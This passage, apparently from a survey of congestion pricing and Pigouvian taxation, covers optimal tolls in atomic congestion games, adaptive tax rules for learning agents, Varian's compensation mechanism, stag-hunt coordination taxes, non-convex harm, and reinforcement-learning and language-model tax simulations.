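The planner therefore needs to know how delay depends on traffic on every road, how many people are driving, and how many of them value time at each rate, but not which drivers those are. This is less than personalized tolls require, but it is still a lot to know about people whose preferences nobody observes directly. *The Robustness of Marginal-Cost Taxes in Affine Congestion Games* (Brown and Marden, 2024) describes a simple setting in which scaled-up or scaled-down marginal cost tolls are guaranteed to improve on no tolls, even if the planner does not know how sensitive drivers are to them.

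### When each driver changes the traffic

The results so far rely on a crowd in which one driver makes no difference. With a few drivers, or a few companies that each send one large shipment, every choice visibly changes the delay. The harm is then a difference instead of a derivative. If $x$ drivers use a road, each of the other $x-1$ would need $l(x-1)$ hours without this driver and needs $l(x)$ with them. The marginal cost toll becomes

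$$(x-1)\,\big(l(x) - l(x-1)\big)$$

On a road that takes as many hours as it has drivers, this is $x-1$. A driver who has the road alone pays nothing.

On a road with $x$ drivers, one driver's delay plus toll is $x\,l(x) - (x-1)\,l(x-1)$, which is what that driver adds to total delay. So when a driver switches routes, their own cost changes by the same amount as total delay. At the efficient outcome no switch can lower total delay, so no driver can gain by switching. The efficient outcome is therefore an equilibrium, and the price of stability is 1.

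Unfortunately, the same reasoning implies that any outcome no single driver can improve is now an equilibrium too, even if two drivers could improve it greatly by switching together. This can happen when each driver is a sizable and indivisible part of the traffic. It cannot happen in a large population with convex costs, because an outcome that no small group can improve is then already the best one.

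*Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two drivers whose total delay is 2 without tolls and 6 in the worst equilibrium with marginal cost tolls. These totals arise when drivers A and B each have a direct road to their destination and a three-road detour whose middle road is the other driver's direct road. Every road takes as many hours as there are drivers on it.

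If both drive directly, each needs one hour and the total is two hours. If both take their detours, each of the six roads carries one driver, so each driver needs three hours and the total is six. Without tolls, they would not stay on the detours. A could return to the direct road and share it with B, which takes two hours instead of three. B would then need four hours on the detour and would return as well.

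With marginal cost tolls, neither driver pays anything on the detours because each is alone on every road. If A returned to the direct road, A would spend two hours there and pay a toll of 1 for slowing B down. The total of 3 is the same as on the detour, so A has no reason to return, and neither does B. The toll discourages the selfish move that would have led both drivers out of the bad outcome. The example doesn't depend on the tie. If the outer roads of each detour took 0.9 hours instead of 1, both drivers would strictly prefer to stay on the detours, and their total travel time would be 5.6 hours.

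Bad equilibria also exist without tolls. Roughgarden describes four drivers among three towns, where every road that affects total delay again takes as many hours as it has drivers. Each driver can go directly or through the third town. If all go directly, total delay is 4 hours. If all go through the third town, it is 10 hours, and no driver gains by switching alone. The ratio between these totals, 5/2, is the largest possible when each driver adds the same amount of traffic and delays rise linearly with traffic. Marginal cost tolls fail to remove the bad equilibrium in this example too.

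### Tolls designed for the worst equilibrium

Paccagnan and colleagues look for the tolls that minimize the price of anarchy. They concentrate on local tolls, which depend only on the road's own delay function and, if the planner wishes, its current traffic. A planner who knows the whole network and every driver's origin and destination could also base tolls on that information. But Chandan, Paccagnan and colleagues point out in *Computing Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* that such tolls need recomputing whenever the network changes, and that the work grows exponentially with the number of users and the size of the network.

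To see how they find the tolls, compare an equilibrium with the efficient outcome on a single road. Let $k$ drivers use the road in both outcomes, $y$ only in the equilibrium and $z$ only in the efficient outcome. Traffic is then $u = k + y$ in equilibrium and $v = k + z$ in the efficient outcome. Write $c(u)$ for delay plus toll when $u$ drivers are on the road. The planner wants to choose $c$ so that for every possible $k$, $y$ and $z$

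$$v\,l(v) - \rho\,u\,l(u) + y\,c(u) - z\,c(u+1) \ge 0$$

with the number $\rho$ as large as possible.

Adding this inequality up over all roads bounds the price of anarchy. The first terms add up to the efficient total delay and the second terms to $\rho$ times the equilibrium total delay. The last two terms compare what drivers bear on the roads they would leave with what they would bear on the roads they would join, if each switched alone to the efficient route. Nobody gains from such a switch in equilibrium, so over all roads these terms add up to zero or less. The efficient total is therefore at least $\rho$ times the equilibrium total, and the price of anarchy is at most $1/\rho$.

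For a given delay function, the unknowns $\rho$ and $c(1), c(2), \dots$ are only multiplied by known numbers, so this is again a linear program. The toll is $c$ minus the delay. If some tolls are negative, the planner can make them positive by multiplying $c$ on all roads by the same large enough constant, which does not change the equilibria. Paccagnan and colleagues also prove that the bound is exact, so no other local toll has a lower price of anarchy.

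If a road's delay is a sum of simple parts, such as $3x + 2x^2$, the best toll is 3 times the best toll for $x$ plus 2 times the best toll for $x^2$. A planner can therefore solve one program for each part in advance and combine the answers, rather than solve a separate program for every road.

The table gives the price of anarchy over all possible networks when delays are polynomials in traffic. Degree 1 means linear delays. The last column comes from earlier work on tolls that use information about the whole network.

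| Highest degree | No toll | Marginal cost toll | Best constant local toll | Best local toll | Toll using the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.15 | 2.012 | 2 |
| 2 | 9.58 | 13.00 | 5.33 | 5.101 | 5 |
| 3 | 41.54 | 57.36 | 18.36 | 15.551 | 15 |
| 4 | 267.64 | 391.00 | 89.41 | 55.452 | 52 |
| 6 | 12,345.20 | 21,337.00 | 3,325.58 | 967.533 | 877 |

In every row, marginal cost tolls are worse than no tolls. For linear delays, the best local toll comes within 1 percent of the toll that uses information about the whole network. A constant toll, which ignores current traffic, also comes close up to degree 3, but the gap grows as delays become steeper.

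The best tolls are quite different from marginal cost tolls. On a road that takes as many hours as it has drivers, the marginal cost toll is 0, 1, 2 and 3 for one to four drivers, while the formula from Paccagnan and colleagues gives about 1.01, 1.02, 1.06 and 1.19. A constant toll of about 0.87 on the same road is enough to achieve the 2.15 in the table. In both of the bad equilibria above, some drivers use two or three roads when one would be enough. Marginal cost tolls don't discourage this because a driver pays nothing on an empty road. A toll of about 1 on every such road makes a three-road detour cost about 2 more in tolls than the direct road, which eliminates both bad equilibria.

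These are worst cases over every network that fits the description, and a typical network may do much better. Paccagnan and colleagues mention earlier work in which marginal cost tolls become efficient as the number of drivers on a fixed network grows. This is consistent with the table, where the worst network can change with the number of drivers. They also leave open whether tolls that improve the worst equilibrium make better equilibria worse. Marginal cost tolls at least guarantee an efficient equilibrium, so a planner who can steer players to it may still prefer them.

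### Players who already bear part of the harm

A large player may bear some of the harm it causes. Roughgarden considers players who can split their traffic among several routes. Such a player accounts for the delay it causes its own vehicles and ignores only the delay it causes others. If one company owned all the traffic on Pigou's two roads, the right toll would be zero, because the company would have no one else to delay. Without a toll, it would send half its trucks down each road. If the planner charged the usual toll of 1/2 for the fast road, the company would minimize $x^2 + (1-x) + x/2$ and send only a quarter of its trucks that way, which would raise total delay from 0.75 to 0.8125.

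As the economist James Buchanan argued in 1969, a producer with market power should also pay less than the harm it does to others, though for a different reason. A company without competitors produces too little, because selling more would lower its price. If its production pollutes, its low output already limits the pollution, and a tax equal to the full harm would reduce output too much.

Suppose buyers pay $12 - q$ per unit when $q$ units are on sale, and each unit costs 2 to make and does 6 of harm to third parties. The efficient quantity is 4 units, where the price equals the full cost of 8. Competing firms would produce 10 units without a tax and 4 with the Pigouvian tax of 6 per unit, which equals the harm. A single seller has revenue $q(12-q)$ and marginal revenue $12 - 2q$, so it would produce 5 units without a tax. The Pigouvian tax would cut this to 2 units, while a tax of 2 would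 lead to the efficient 4.

The value to buyers, minus production costs and harm, is 7.5 without a tax, 8 with a tax of 2 and 6 with a tax of 6, so the full Pigouvian tax is worse than no tax here. The right tax is the harm per unit minus the gap between the price and the seller's revenue from one more unit, measured at the efficient output. That output is 4 units, where the price is 8 and the extra revenue is 4, so the tax is 6 − 4 = 2. If each unit did only 4 of harm, the efficient output would be 6 units, more than the seller makes without a tax, and the planner should pay the seller 2 per unit.

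## Finding the tax level without knowing players' preferences

To calculate a Pigouvian tax in advance, a planner must know how harm grows with the taxed activity and how much of the activity is efficient. The efficient amount depends on what the activity is worth to the people who do it, which they know much better than the planner does.

Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, describe a factory that does 50 cents of harm with each extra unit of output, but would do only 20 cents with smoke control and other worthwhile changes. As with a road toll, the right tax is the harm at the efficient level, here 20 cents, so the planner has to estimate the harm in a situation that nobody has yet observed. Even today's harm is hard to value in money, because pollution affects many people and damages things like health and scenery. The planner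 could tax the current harm, let the factory react, estimate the harm again and repeat. But Baumol and Oates warn that the tax might never settle, and that governments could hardly keep redoing such difficult estimates.

### Setting a target and adjusting the tax to meet it

Baumol and Oates suggest that the authority choose a standard, such as a maximum level of sulfur dioxide in a city's air, instead of trying to price the harm. It then taxes every polluter at the same rate per unit of emissions and raises the rate if the air is still too dirty. It has to measure emissions and air quality, but it does not need to know anyone's costs. According to *Efficiency without optimality*, a history of pollution pricing in the late 1960s, Allen Kneese and Blair Bower had already suggested uniform taxes of this kind in 1968.

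A uniform tax that meets an emissions standard does so at the lowest total cost. Suppose factories A and B each emit 110 tons and the city wants to halve the total. After cutting $n$ tons, A can cut the next one for about $n$ dollars, while B needs $10n$ dollars. At a tax of $100 a ton, each factory cuts until the next ton would cost $100, so A cuts 100 tons and B cuts 10, for a total cost of $5,500. Shifting cuts from one factory to the other cannot save money, because the next ton costs both the same. Ordering each factory to cut 55 tons would cost about $16,600. In one river study by Kneese and Bower, uniform taxes would have cost about half as much as direct controls.

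The result requires firms only to minimize their costs, which firms that pursue growth or sales instead of profit also want to do. Firms must also take the tax rate and input prices as given. The proof limits only total emissions, so it applies when a ton of emissions does the same harm wherever it comes from.

The planner needs little information for this method but has no assurance that the target is worth reaching. If each ton in the example did $30 of harm, the city would spend $5,500 to avoid $3,300 of harm. Baumol and Oates therefore recommend standards only where the harm is clearly serious and reducing it is fairly cheap. The planner can also revise the target using what the tax rate shows about costs. At a rate of $100, for example, the planner can infer that the last ton cut cost about $100. But frequent revisions are expensive for firms, which must build plants that can adapt to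 different rates.

### Charging for the harm at current use

A road authority can often measure the harm from congestion by observing how traffic slows as a road fills up, but it may not know how many people want to drive or how badly. *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing* (Sandholm, 2002) studies a planner who does not know how much delay each commuter would accept before staying home. The planner can count the cars on each street but cannot follow individual drivers.

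If the planner could track drivers, it could use the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism. Each driver would report how much the trip is worth to them, and the planner would assign routes and set payments that make honest reporting a dominant strategy. If the planner can't track drivers, a driver assigned a roundabout route could take the short one instead.

Sandholm's planner instead charges the external harm at current traffic, $x\,l'(x)$, on every street and updates the toll as traffic changes. Sandholm proves that drivers then reach the efficient outcome from any starting point, on any network that meets the conditions below. Taken together, drivers must tend to move toward routes that are currently better for them, tolls included, and some must keep switching as long as anyone could gain by switching. They do not have to work out the equilibrium or predict one another.

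Total delay falls along the way because the toll makes each driver's cost equal to what that driver adds to total delay. On Pigou's two roads, with a share $x$ of the drivers on the fast road, the total delay of $x^2 - x + 1$ changes over time at the rate

$$(2x - 1)\,\frac{dx}{dt}$$

With the toll, delay plus toll is $2x$ on the fast road and 1 on the slow road, so $2x-1$ is also what a driver saves by leaving the fast road. Drivers leave when it is positive and join when it is negative, so $dx/dt$ has the opposite sign. The product of $2x-1$ and $dx/dt$ is therefore negative, and total delay keeps falling until half the drivers are on each road.

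On a larger network with a fixed number of drivers, let $x_i$ be the traffic on route $i$ and $c_i$ its delay plus toll. Total delay changes at the rate

$$\sum_i c_i\,\frac{dx_i}{dt}$$

which is negative whenever drivers tend to move from expensive routes to cheap ones. If each street's marginal cost rises with traffic, the process can stop only at the efficient outcome.

The same toll also leads the right people to stay home. Suppose a road takes $x$ hours when $x$ thousand people use it. The keenest driver values the trip at three hours, and the value falls steadily by an hour for each further thousand drivers. Without a toll, 1,500 people drive. With the toll, 1,000 do, each spending an hour on the road and paying a toll equivalent to another hour. This is efficient because the thousandth driver values the trip at two hours and adds two hours to total travel time, including their own.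 If demand grows until the keenest driver values the trip at six hours, the same formula raises the toll to two hours and the efficient number, 2,000, drive. If the toll stayed fixed at one hour, 2,500 would drive.

The planner therefore does not need to know how many people want to travel, what their trips are worth or what the efficient traffic is. Once traffic settles, the planner can also fix the tolls at their current levels, and until demand changes, drivers will return to the efficient outcome after any disturbance. When the number of drivers is fixed, a variant of the scheme can fund its subsidies entirely from its tolls. On Pigou's roads, each driver on the fast road would pay the equivalent of 15 minutes, and each driver on the slow road would receive the same amount.

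*Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (2026) studies fixed tolls for travelers who learn about routes only from their own trips. In one example, as travelers become more patient, total travel time approaches 1/2 without tolls and 7/16, the minimum, with tolls. Learning takes time, so travelers in this example who care little about future trips always choose one route and never find out about the other.

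Sandholm's planner still has to know how much one more car slows each street. The model also assumes that all drivers trade time against money at the same known rate, although they may value the trip itself differently. *Nash Equilibrium Learning In Large Populations With First-Order Payoff Modifications* (2025) does not need the exact rate in an example like Braess's paradox, where half the drivers use a middle route that should be nearly empty. The toll on that route builds up while people use it and fades only slowly, so it eventually becomes high enough whatever the rate is. This works because the planner knows which route should be nearly empty, much as Baumol and Oates's authority knows its target.

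### Changing the tax more slowly than players learn

Many taxes cannot change from minute to minute, and a tax that lags behind behavior can overshoot. Suppose the authority on Pigou's two roads measures the external harm each year and charges it as next year's toll. The toll then alternates between zero, which fills the fast road, and one hour, which empties it. If the authority moves the toll only a quarter of the way toward the measured harm each year, the toll rises from 0 to 0.25, 0.375 and then 0.4375 hours, approaching the correct 0.5.

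Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, turn this kind of gradual adjustment into a general rule, which an earlier paper, *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design* (2022), also uses. Player $i$ chooses a quantity $x_i$ and pays $p_i$ per unit. After round $k$, the planner sets

$$p_{i,k+1} = (1-\beta_k)\,p_{i,k} + \beta_k\,e_i(x_k), \qquad e_i(x) = \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial x_i}$$

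Here $\Phi$ is the social cost and $\ell_i$ is the player's own cost, so $e_i$ is the external harm of one more unit. In each round, the planner closes a fraction $\beta_k$, between 0 and 1, of the gap between the tax and the harm. If the tax stops changing, it equals the harm. Each player's own marginal cost plus the tax then equals the marginal social cost, so the outcome is efficient.

Meanwhile, the players adjust too, moving a fraction $\gamma_k$ of the way toward a new strategy in each round. They may choose the best response to what the others just did, or follow some other learning rule. Maheshwari and colleagues prove that the taxes and strategies converge under several conditions:

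- Every fixed tax leads to a single equilibrium, and the players' learning reaches it. The social cost is strictly convex, so there is only one efficient outcome.
- Both fractions shrink over time, but slowly enough that their sums grow without limit, while the sums of their squares stay finite. The tax can then travel any distance it needs to, while its overshoots die out.
- The ratio $\beta_k/\gamma_k$ goes to zero, so players eventually learn much faster than the tax changes. For example, $\gamma_k = k^{-0.6}$ and $\beta_k = k^{-0.9}$ satisfy this. After 100 rounds, players close about 6 percent of their gap per round and the planner closes about 1.6 percent.
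- Strategies and taxes stay within bounds, and the tax would approach the right level if players were always in equilibrium, that is, if $p$ followed $dp/dt = e(x^*(p)) - p$, where $x^*(p)$ is the equilibrium under tax $p$. On Pigou's roads the right-hand side is $1-2p$, which pushes the toll toward 1/2 from either side.

For road networks in general, the convergence proof requires that the toll start near its correct level and that every route tied for cheapest at the efficient outcome carry some traffic. For some other games, including some in which each player's cost depends on a weighted sum of the others' choices, convergence has been proved from any starting point.

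A planner who tries small changes in the tax and keeps those that lower the social cost can get stuck, as Maheshwari and colleagues show. Suppose the travel time on each of two roads, in hours, equals the share of drivers who take it, and the first road has a toll of 2 while the second is free. Everyone takes the second road, and a small change in either toll makes no one switch, so the planner finds no improvement. Under the rule of Maheshwari and colleagues, the toll on the empty first road falls because nobody there causes harm, and the toll on the crowded second road rises. Drivers soon start to return to the first road, and both tolls settle at 1/2.

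In general, the planner still needs to know each player's own marginal cost to calculate $e_i$, and this is hard to learn when preferences are private. This is not a problem on a road, because the harm depends only on traffic and on how sharply delay rises with it. Similarly, if each household's private cost of using electricity depends only on its own use, that cost appears in both terms of $e_i$ and cancels, leaving only the strain on the grid.

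Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Incentive Design without Hypergradients*, use a rule that never refers to players' own costs:

$$p_{i,k+1} = p_{i,k} + \beta_k\,\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial x_i}$$

The planner raises a player's tax when more of that player's activity would raise the social cost $\Phi$, and lowers it when more activity would reduce $\Phi$. This rule provably converges if each tax leads to a single equilibrium, the players approach that equilibrium faster than the tax changes, and the planner starts with a range of taxes that contains the right one. The planner must know how $\Phi$ changes with players' choices, so the rule suits a planner with its own objective, such as a steady load on a power grid. If $\Phi$ includes the players' private costs, the planner must know those too.

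Another approach is to estimate preferences from how players react to each tax. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026) does this for players whose choices do not affect one another. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) extends it to players who affect one another over time and whose responses are noisy.

A planner can also try to smooth the way players adjust. *Learning in Large Populations With Anticipatory Payoffs* (2026) proposes a toll on routes where congestion is growing and a bonus on routes where it is easing, so that drivers take into account the congestion their own switching creates. Both disappear when traffic stops changing, so they do not correct an inefficient equilibrium.

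### Having the players report the harm

Sometimes the players know the harm better than a planner could, but a victim who expects compensation has an incentive to exaggerate it, and a polluter who expects a tax has an incentive to understate it. Varian (1994), in *A Solution to the Problem of Externalities When Agents Are Well-Informed*, proposes a compensation mechanism that removes both incentives.

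Suppose a polluter sells each unit of output for 12. Making $x$ units costs $x^2/2$ and does $x^2/2$ of harm to one victim, so the next unit costs about $x$ to make and does about $x$ of harm. Without a tax, the polluter makes 12 units for a profit of 72, while the victim loses 72. The efficient output is 6 units, where the price of 12 equals the next unit's production cost of 6 plus its harm of 6. Their combined gain is then 36 instead of 0.

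The mechanism has two stages. First, the polluter names a price $p_1$ and the victim names a price $p_2$, each as a statement of the harm done by one more unit. Then the polluter chooses its output, and the two receive

$$\text{polluter: } 12x - \frac{x^2}{2} - p_2 x - (p_1-p_2)^2, \qquad \text{victim: } p_1 x - \frac{x^2}{2}$$

The polluter pays a tax at the rate the victim named, and the victim receives compensation at the rate the polluter named. The polluter also pays a penalty if the two rates differ.

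In the second stage, the polluter produces until the next unit costs $12-p_2$, so it makes $12-p_2$ units. In the first stage, $p_1$ affects the polluter's payoff only through the penalty, so the polluter wants to name the same price as the victim. The victim's announcement determines how much the polluter produces, but not the victim's compensation per unit. The victim wants more output if $p_1$ exceeds the harm from the next unit and less if $p_1$ is below it.

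Suppose the polluter names 8. The victim then wants 8 units, because the eighth unit does about 8 of harm, and gets them by naming 4. But if the victim names 4, the polluter would rather have named 4 too. With compensation of 4 per unit, however, the victim wants only 4 units and names 8. Only when both name 6 does neither want to change. The polluter then makes 6 units, and 6 is the true marginal harm. In general, with a price $r$, a production cost $c(x)$ and a harm $e(x)$, the three conditions

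$$r = c'(x) + p_2, \qquad p_1 = p_2, \qquad p_1 = e'(x)$$

together give $r = c'(x) + e'(x)$, which is the condition for efficiency.

This solution is a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that the players' choices must form an equilibrium in every later stage of the game, whatever happened before. Without this requirement, the victim could take the polluter's output as given, and any price that both of them named could be part of a Nash equilibrium.

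The planner doesn't need to know the costs or the harm, but the victim has to predict how output responds to the tax, and the polluter has to know the harm to predict what price the victim will name. Varian also describes a simple learning process for players who know less. The polluter repeats the price that the victim named last time, and the victim changes its own price in whichever direction would have raised its profit. If the prices start near the right level and the changes are small enough, the prices converge to that level without either firm knowing the other's costs.

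The planner also needs the power to tax, since the polluter earns only 18 under the mechanism and 72 without it. Taxes and compensation cancel out in equilibrium, but the two firms can profit at the planner's expense by colluding. If the polluter names a price of 7 and the victim names 5, the polluter makes 7 units and the firms together earn 45 instead of 36. The planner receives 35 in tax and 4 in penalties but pays out 49 in compensation. Varian proposes a penalty proportional to the gap between the two prices, at a rate high enough to make this collusion unprofitable.

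### Taxes found by learning algorithms

Another approach is to search for good taxes in a simulated economy. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained simulated workers and a simulated planner together by reinforcement learning, which is learning from rewards by trial and error. The planner chose income taxes based on their effect on welfare, equality and output, not on external harm. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that in a one-step economy the planner's taxes matched those from economist Emmanuel Saez's formula. In a more complex simulation with four agents who gather materials, trade and build, its taxes beat the formula's by 8 percent on total welfare and 12 percent on equality multiplied by productivity. Some highly skilled agents learned to avoid tax by shifting income over time. In *LOPT* (2023), a planner learns Pigouvian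 taxes and allowances for agents who are also learning in social dilemmas.

In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) used a language model to play both the planner and up to 100 workers, whose skills were drawn to match US census data. As in the work on slow tax updates, workers needed time to adapt. Welfare reached 62 percent of the best possible level when the planner could change the tax every 8 steps and 90 percent when it had to wait 128 steps, though it made a similar number of changes (about 40 and 47). But the planner could see summaries of how well off the workers were, which no government can observe directly, and the workers' preferences came from the simulation's own formulas and prompts. Taxes that work well on these workers may not work as well on real taxpayers.

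## When the tax leaves a bad equilibrium in place

Many results on adjustable taxes assume that each tax leads to a single equilibrium, but the stag hunt has two. The hunters can settle on stag and get 4 each, or on hare and get 3 each, and a tax set exactly at the external harm may not change what they hunt.

### Taxing hare in the stag hunt

If the tax on hare equals the harm to the partner, which is 4 when the partner hunts stag and 0 otherwise, the payoffs become:

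| Tax equal to the harm | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, −1 |
| A hunts hare | −1, 0 | 3, 3 |

A player who deserts a stag hunter now loses 5 instead of 1, so the good equilibrium is more secure. But two hare hunters pay no tax, and if only one of them switched to stag, that player's payoff would still drop from 3 to 0.

The tax does help hunters who are unsure what their partner will do. If the partner hunts stag with probability $p$, stag still yields $4p$ on average, while hare now yields $3(1-p) - p = 3 - 4p$. Stag is better once $p$ exceeds three eighths, down from three quarters without the tax. The lower threshold makes no difference to hunters who have only seen each other come home with hares, because they believe $p$ is close to zero.

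A flat tax $t$ on hare, which a hunter pays whatever the partner does, cuts the payoff from hare to $3-t$. If $t$ is above 3, stag is dominant, so the all-hare equilibrium disappears and nobody pays the tax. At any lower tax the all-hare equilibrium survives, but a hunter needs less confidence in the partner to hunt stag. The probability $p$ that the partner hunts stag must exceed $(3-t)/4$, which is one half when the tax is 1.

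That halfway point has a special role in game theory. When both players have the same two strategies and the same payoffs, an equilibrium is risk dominant if its strategy is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to do either thing. Without a tax, stag yields 2 against such a partner and hare yields 3, so hare is risk dominant. With the tax, stag is risk dominant if

$$\tfrac12\cdot 4 + \tfrac12\cdot 0 > 3 - t, \quad\text{that is, if } t > 1$$

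John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who introduced risk dominance, first held that rational players would choose the equilibrium that gives everyone a higher payoff, even if it was riskier. Harsanyi later changed his mind and gave priority to risk dominance. The risk-dominant equilibrium also prevails in the long run in the populations Skyrms describes, where players meet at random. A tax slightly above 1 therefore changes the long-run outcome from hare to stag, although the change may take a very long time.

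Heijmans (2023), in *Unraveling Coordination Problems*, arrives at the same number by another route. Each of two players can join a project at a cost of $c$ and earns $b$ if both join. Both players know the payoffs almost exactly, but not quite, and neither can be sure what the other has seen. This small doubt leaves only one equilibrium. To make it the one in which both join, the planner only has to make joining the better choice for a player who gives the other a 50 percent chance of joining, which takes a subsidy of

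$$c - \frac{b}{2}$$

In the stag hunt, $b$ is 4 and $c$ is the hare given up, worth 3, so the subsidy is 1. A tax of 1 on hare has the same effect on choices. This small amount is enough because paying A makes A more willing to hunt stag, which makes stag safer for B, which in turn makes it safer for A. This only happens if both players know about both payments.

A planner who does not want to rely on such reasoning can tax only hunter A, at more than 3 for hunting hare. A then hunts stag whatever B does. B knows this and also hunts stag, without being taxed, because it pays 4 and hare pays 3. The drawback is that the scheme treats identical hunters differently.

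Risk dominance only roughly predicts what people do. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2021), in *The determinants of efficient behavior in coordination games*, combined eight earlier stag hunt experiments with a new one. People hunted stag more often when it was risk dominant, but their behavior still varied a great deal. In the working paper, Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that risk dominance is neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting which equilibrium people reach. A tax of 1.1 on hare should therefore increase stag hunting without making it universal.

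### When harm levels off

Bad equilibria can also survive a Pigouvian tax on an ordinary shared good. Babaioff, Mundel and Nisan (2021), in *Beyond Pigouvian Taxes*, study people who choose between a shared good, such as driving on a public road, and a less convenient alternative, such as the bus. Rank the population from those who dislike the alternative most to those who mind it least, and let $\alpha(q)$ be what the alternative costs the person at rank $q$ in inconvenience, expressed in money. When a share $q$ of the population uses the good, everyone bears a harm $l(q)$, including the people on the bus. The social cost is

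$$l(q) + \int_q^1 \alpha(z)\,dz$$

The planner knows the harm function $l$ but not $\alpha$, which may also change over time. The Pigouvian tax is $l'(q)$, the harm that one more user does. People use the good if they dislike the alternative by more than the tax, so in equilibrium $\alpha(q) = l'(q)$. The efficient level of use satisfies the same equation, because at that level the harm from one more user equals the inconvenience the good saves that person. So the efficient level is an equilibrium, but there may be others.

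If the harm is convex, the tax leaves no bad equilibrium in place. As $q$ grows, $\alpha$ never rises and $l'$ never falls, so the two curves meet only once and the price of anarchy is 1, whatever people's preferences are. Sandholm's result on tolls that follow current traffic needs a similar condition.

Harm is not always convex. The first few motorboats on a lake may ruin its quiet, while later ones add little. In an example from Babaioff and colleagues, each additional user does harm at a rate of 1 until 12 percent of people use the good, and at a much lower rate, say 0.1, after that. The alternative costs 1.2 for 6 percent of the population and 0.8 for everyone else.

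If everyone uses the good, the tax is 0.1 and everyone is willing to pay it. The social cost is 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.1, or about 0.21. If only the keenest 6 percent use it, the tax is 1, which is more than the good is worth to anyone else, so the others stay away. The social cost is then 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.8, or about 0.81, nearly four times as much. A single newcomer would do more harm than the good is worth to them. The harm per person would fall far enough to justify joining only if a large group joined at once.

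Babaioff and colleagues simulated this kind of example with 1,000 people who reconsidered their choices one at a time. Use settled at 6 percent when 5, 10 or 11.5 percent of people started out as users, but everyone ended up using the good when 12.5 or 50 percent did. The harm rate drops at a point between 11.5 and 12.5 percent.

### The best guarantee without knowing demand

The loss in such examples has no upper limit. It depends on how much the marginal harm $l'$ varies, which Babaioff and colleagues measure by $H$, the ratio of its highest to its lowest value. With the Pigouvian tax, the price of anarchy can be as high as $H$. A constant tax equal to the geometric mean of the lowest and highest marginal harm keeps it to at most $\sqrt H$.

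To see why, suppose marginal harm lies between 0.01 and 1, so that $H$ is 100 and the constant tax is $\sqrt{0.01 \times 1} = 0.1$. People who use the good at this tax avoid an inconvenience of at least 0.1 and do harm of at most 1. People who stay away suffer an inconvenience of at most 0.1 and would have done harm of at least 0.01. Either kind of wrong choice therefore causes society a loss at most ten times that of the right choice, so the price of anarchy is at most 10. Under the Pigouvian tax it could be close to 100.

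No other tax, even one that varies with use, has a better guarantee. Suppose marginal harm is 1 for the first few users and 0.01 for everyone after them, and consider the tax the planner charges when very few people use the good.

- If that tax is 0.1 or more, the good may be worth exactly that much to nearly everyone. Very low use is then an equilibrium, and it costs at least about 0.1 per head in inconvenience. If everyone used the good, the harm would be only about 0.01 per head.
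- If the tax is below 0.1, the good may be worth exactly that much to a handful of people and nothing to the rest. The handful can then be using it in equilibrium, although they do more than ten times as much harm as they gain.

The planner must set the tax before knowing which population it faces, and either level is badly wrong for one of them. Since $H$ can be arbitrarily large, no tax guarantees a limited loss for every harm function. Subsidizing use of the good would not improve the guarantee.

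Small departures from convexity cause little inefficiency. If marginal harm never falls below some rising curve or exceeds it by more than 10 percent, a tax that follows the curve keeps the price of anarchy at or below 1.1.

Similar results hold when the alternative is a shared car instead of a bus, though the toll formula changes. If four people share a car and pay no toll, someone who leaves to drive alone adds three quarters of a car to the traffic, so the toll on driving alone should be three quarters of the marginal harm. If the alternative is a train, whose passengers are unaffected by road congestion, the loss is again unlimited for some harm functions, whatever the toll.

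A constant tax protects against the worst case, but on a road where harm is convex, a fixed toll becomes wrong whenever demand changes, while the Pigouvian toll adjusts. A planner who knows the demand can also avoid the problem by choosing a tax to suit it. The case for a constant tax is therefore strongest when marginal harm falls sharply with use, demand is hard to predict and the planner has no way to steer people toward the better equilibrium.

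### Goods that gain value with more users

Some goods become more useful as more people adopt them. Electric cars are an example, because more charging stations open as more people buy them. Greaker and Midttømme (2014), in *Optimal Environmental Policy with Network Effects*, model a clean and a dirty durable good of this kind. Each period, one random consumer leaves the market and a new one chooses between the goods, considering how many people use each now and how many may use it later.

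In Greaker and Midttømme's model, each purchase of the dirty good makes it more attractive to later buyers, and so causes more pollution than the buyer's own. They call this the externality multiplier effect. A Pigouvian tax on the buyer's own emissions leaves out this extra pollution. In their simulations, the market can stay with the dirty good under such a tax even though society would gain by switching. The best tax changes with the clean good's market share.

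Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that such traps should be rare, because someone can profit by organizing any switch whose benefits exceed its costs. The owner of the better technology could sell it at a loss at first and recover the money once it has many users. Greaker and Midttømme reply that this works only under strict assumptions about property rights and the cost of making deals. They also simulate a market in which only the clean good has such an owner. Because the two goods suit different tastes, the owner may prefer to charge its keenest customers a high price and accept a smaller market share than is best for society. A tax on the dirty good that exceeds the harm it causes can improve on this outcome.

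Greaker and Midttømme find that a Pigouvian tax can also cause a switch away from a dirty good when the losses to its remaining owners outweigh the gain from switching. These owners lose some of the good's benefits as others leave, and they may be stuck with it until it wears out.

### A larger tax for a limited time

A tax that moves players to a better equilibrium can be temporary. If hunters pay a tax of more than 3 on hare until both hunt stag, the planner can abolish it, because a hunter who switched back to hare would still lose 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players would go back to defecting as soon as the tax ended.

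In a large population that meets at random, the planner must keep the tax in place until at least three quarters of people hunt stag. If the tax ends when only 70 percent do, stag yields 2.8 on average against 3 for hare, and the population slides back. The tax must also be large enough to start the shift. If only 5 percent hunt stag at first, it must exceed 2.8 for that share to grow.

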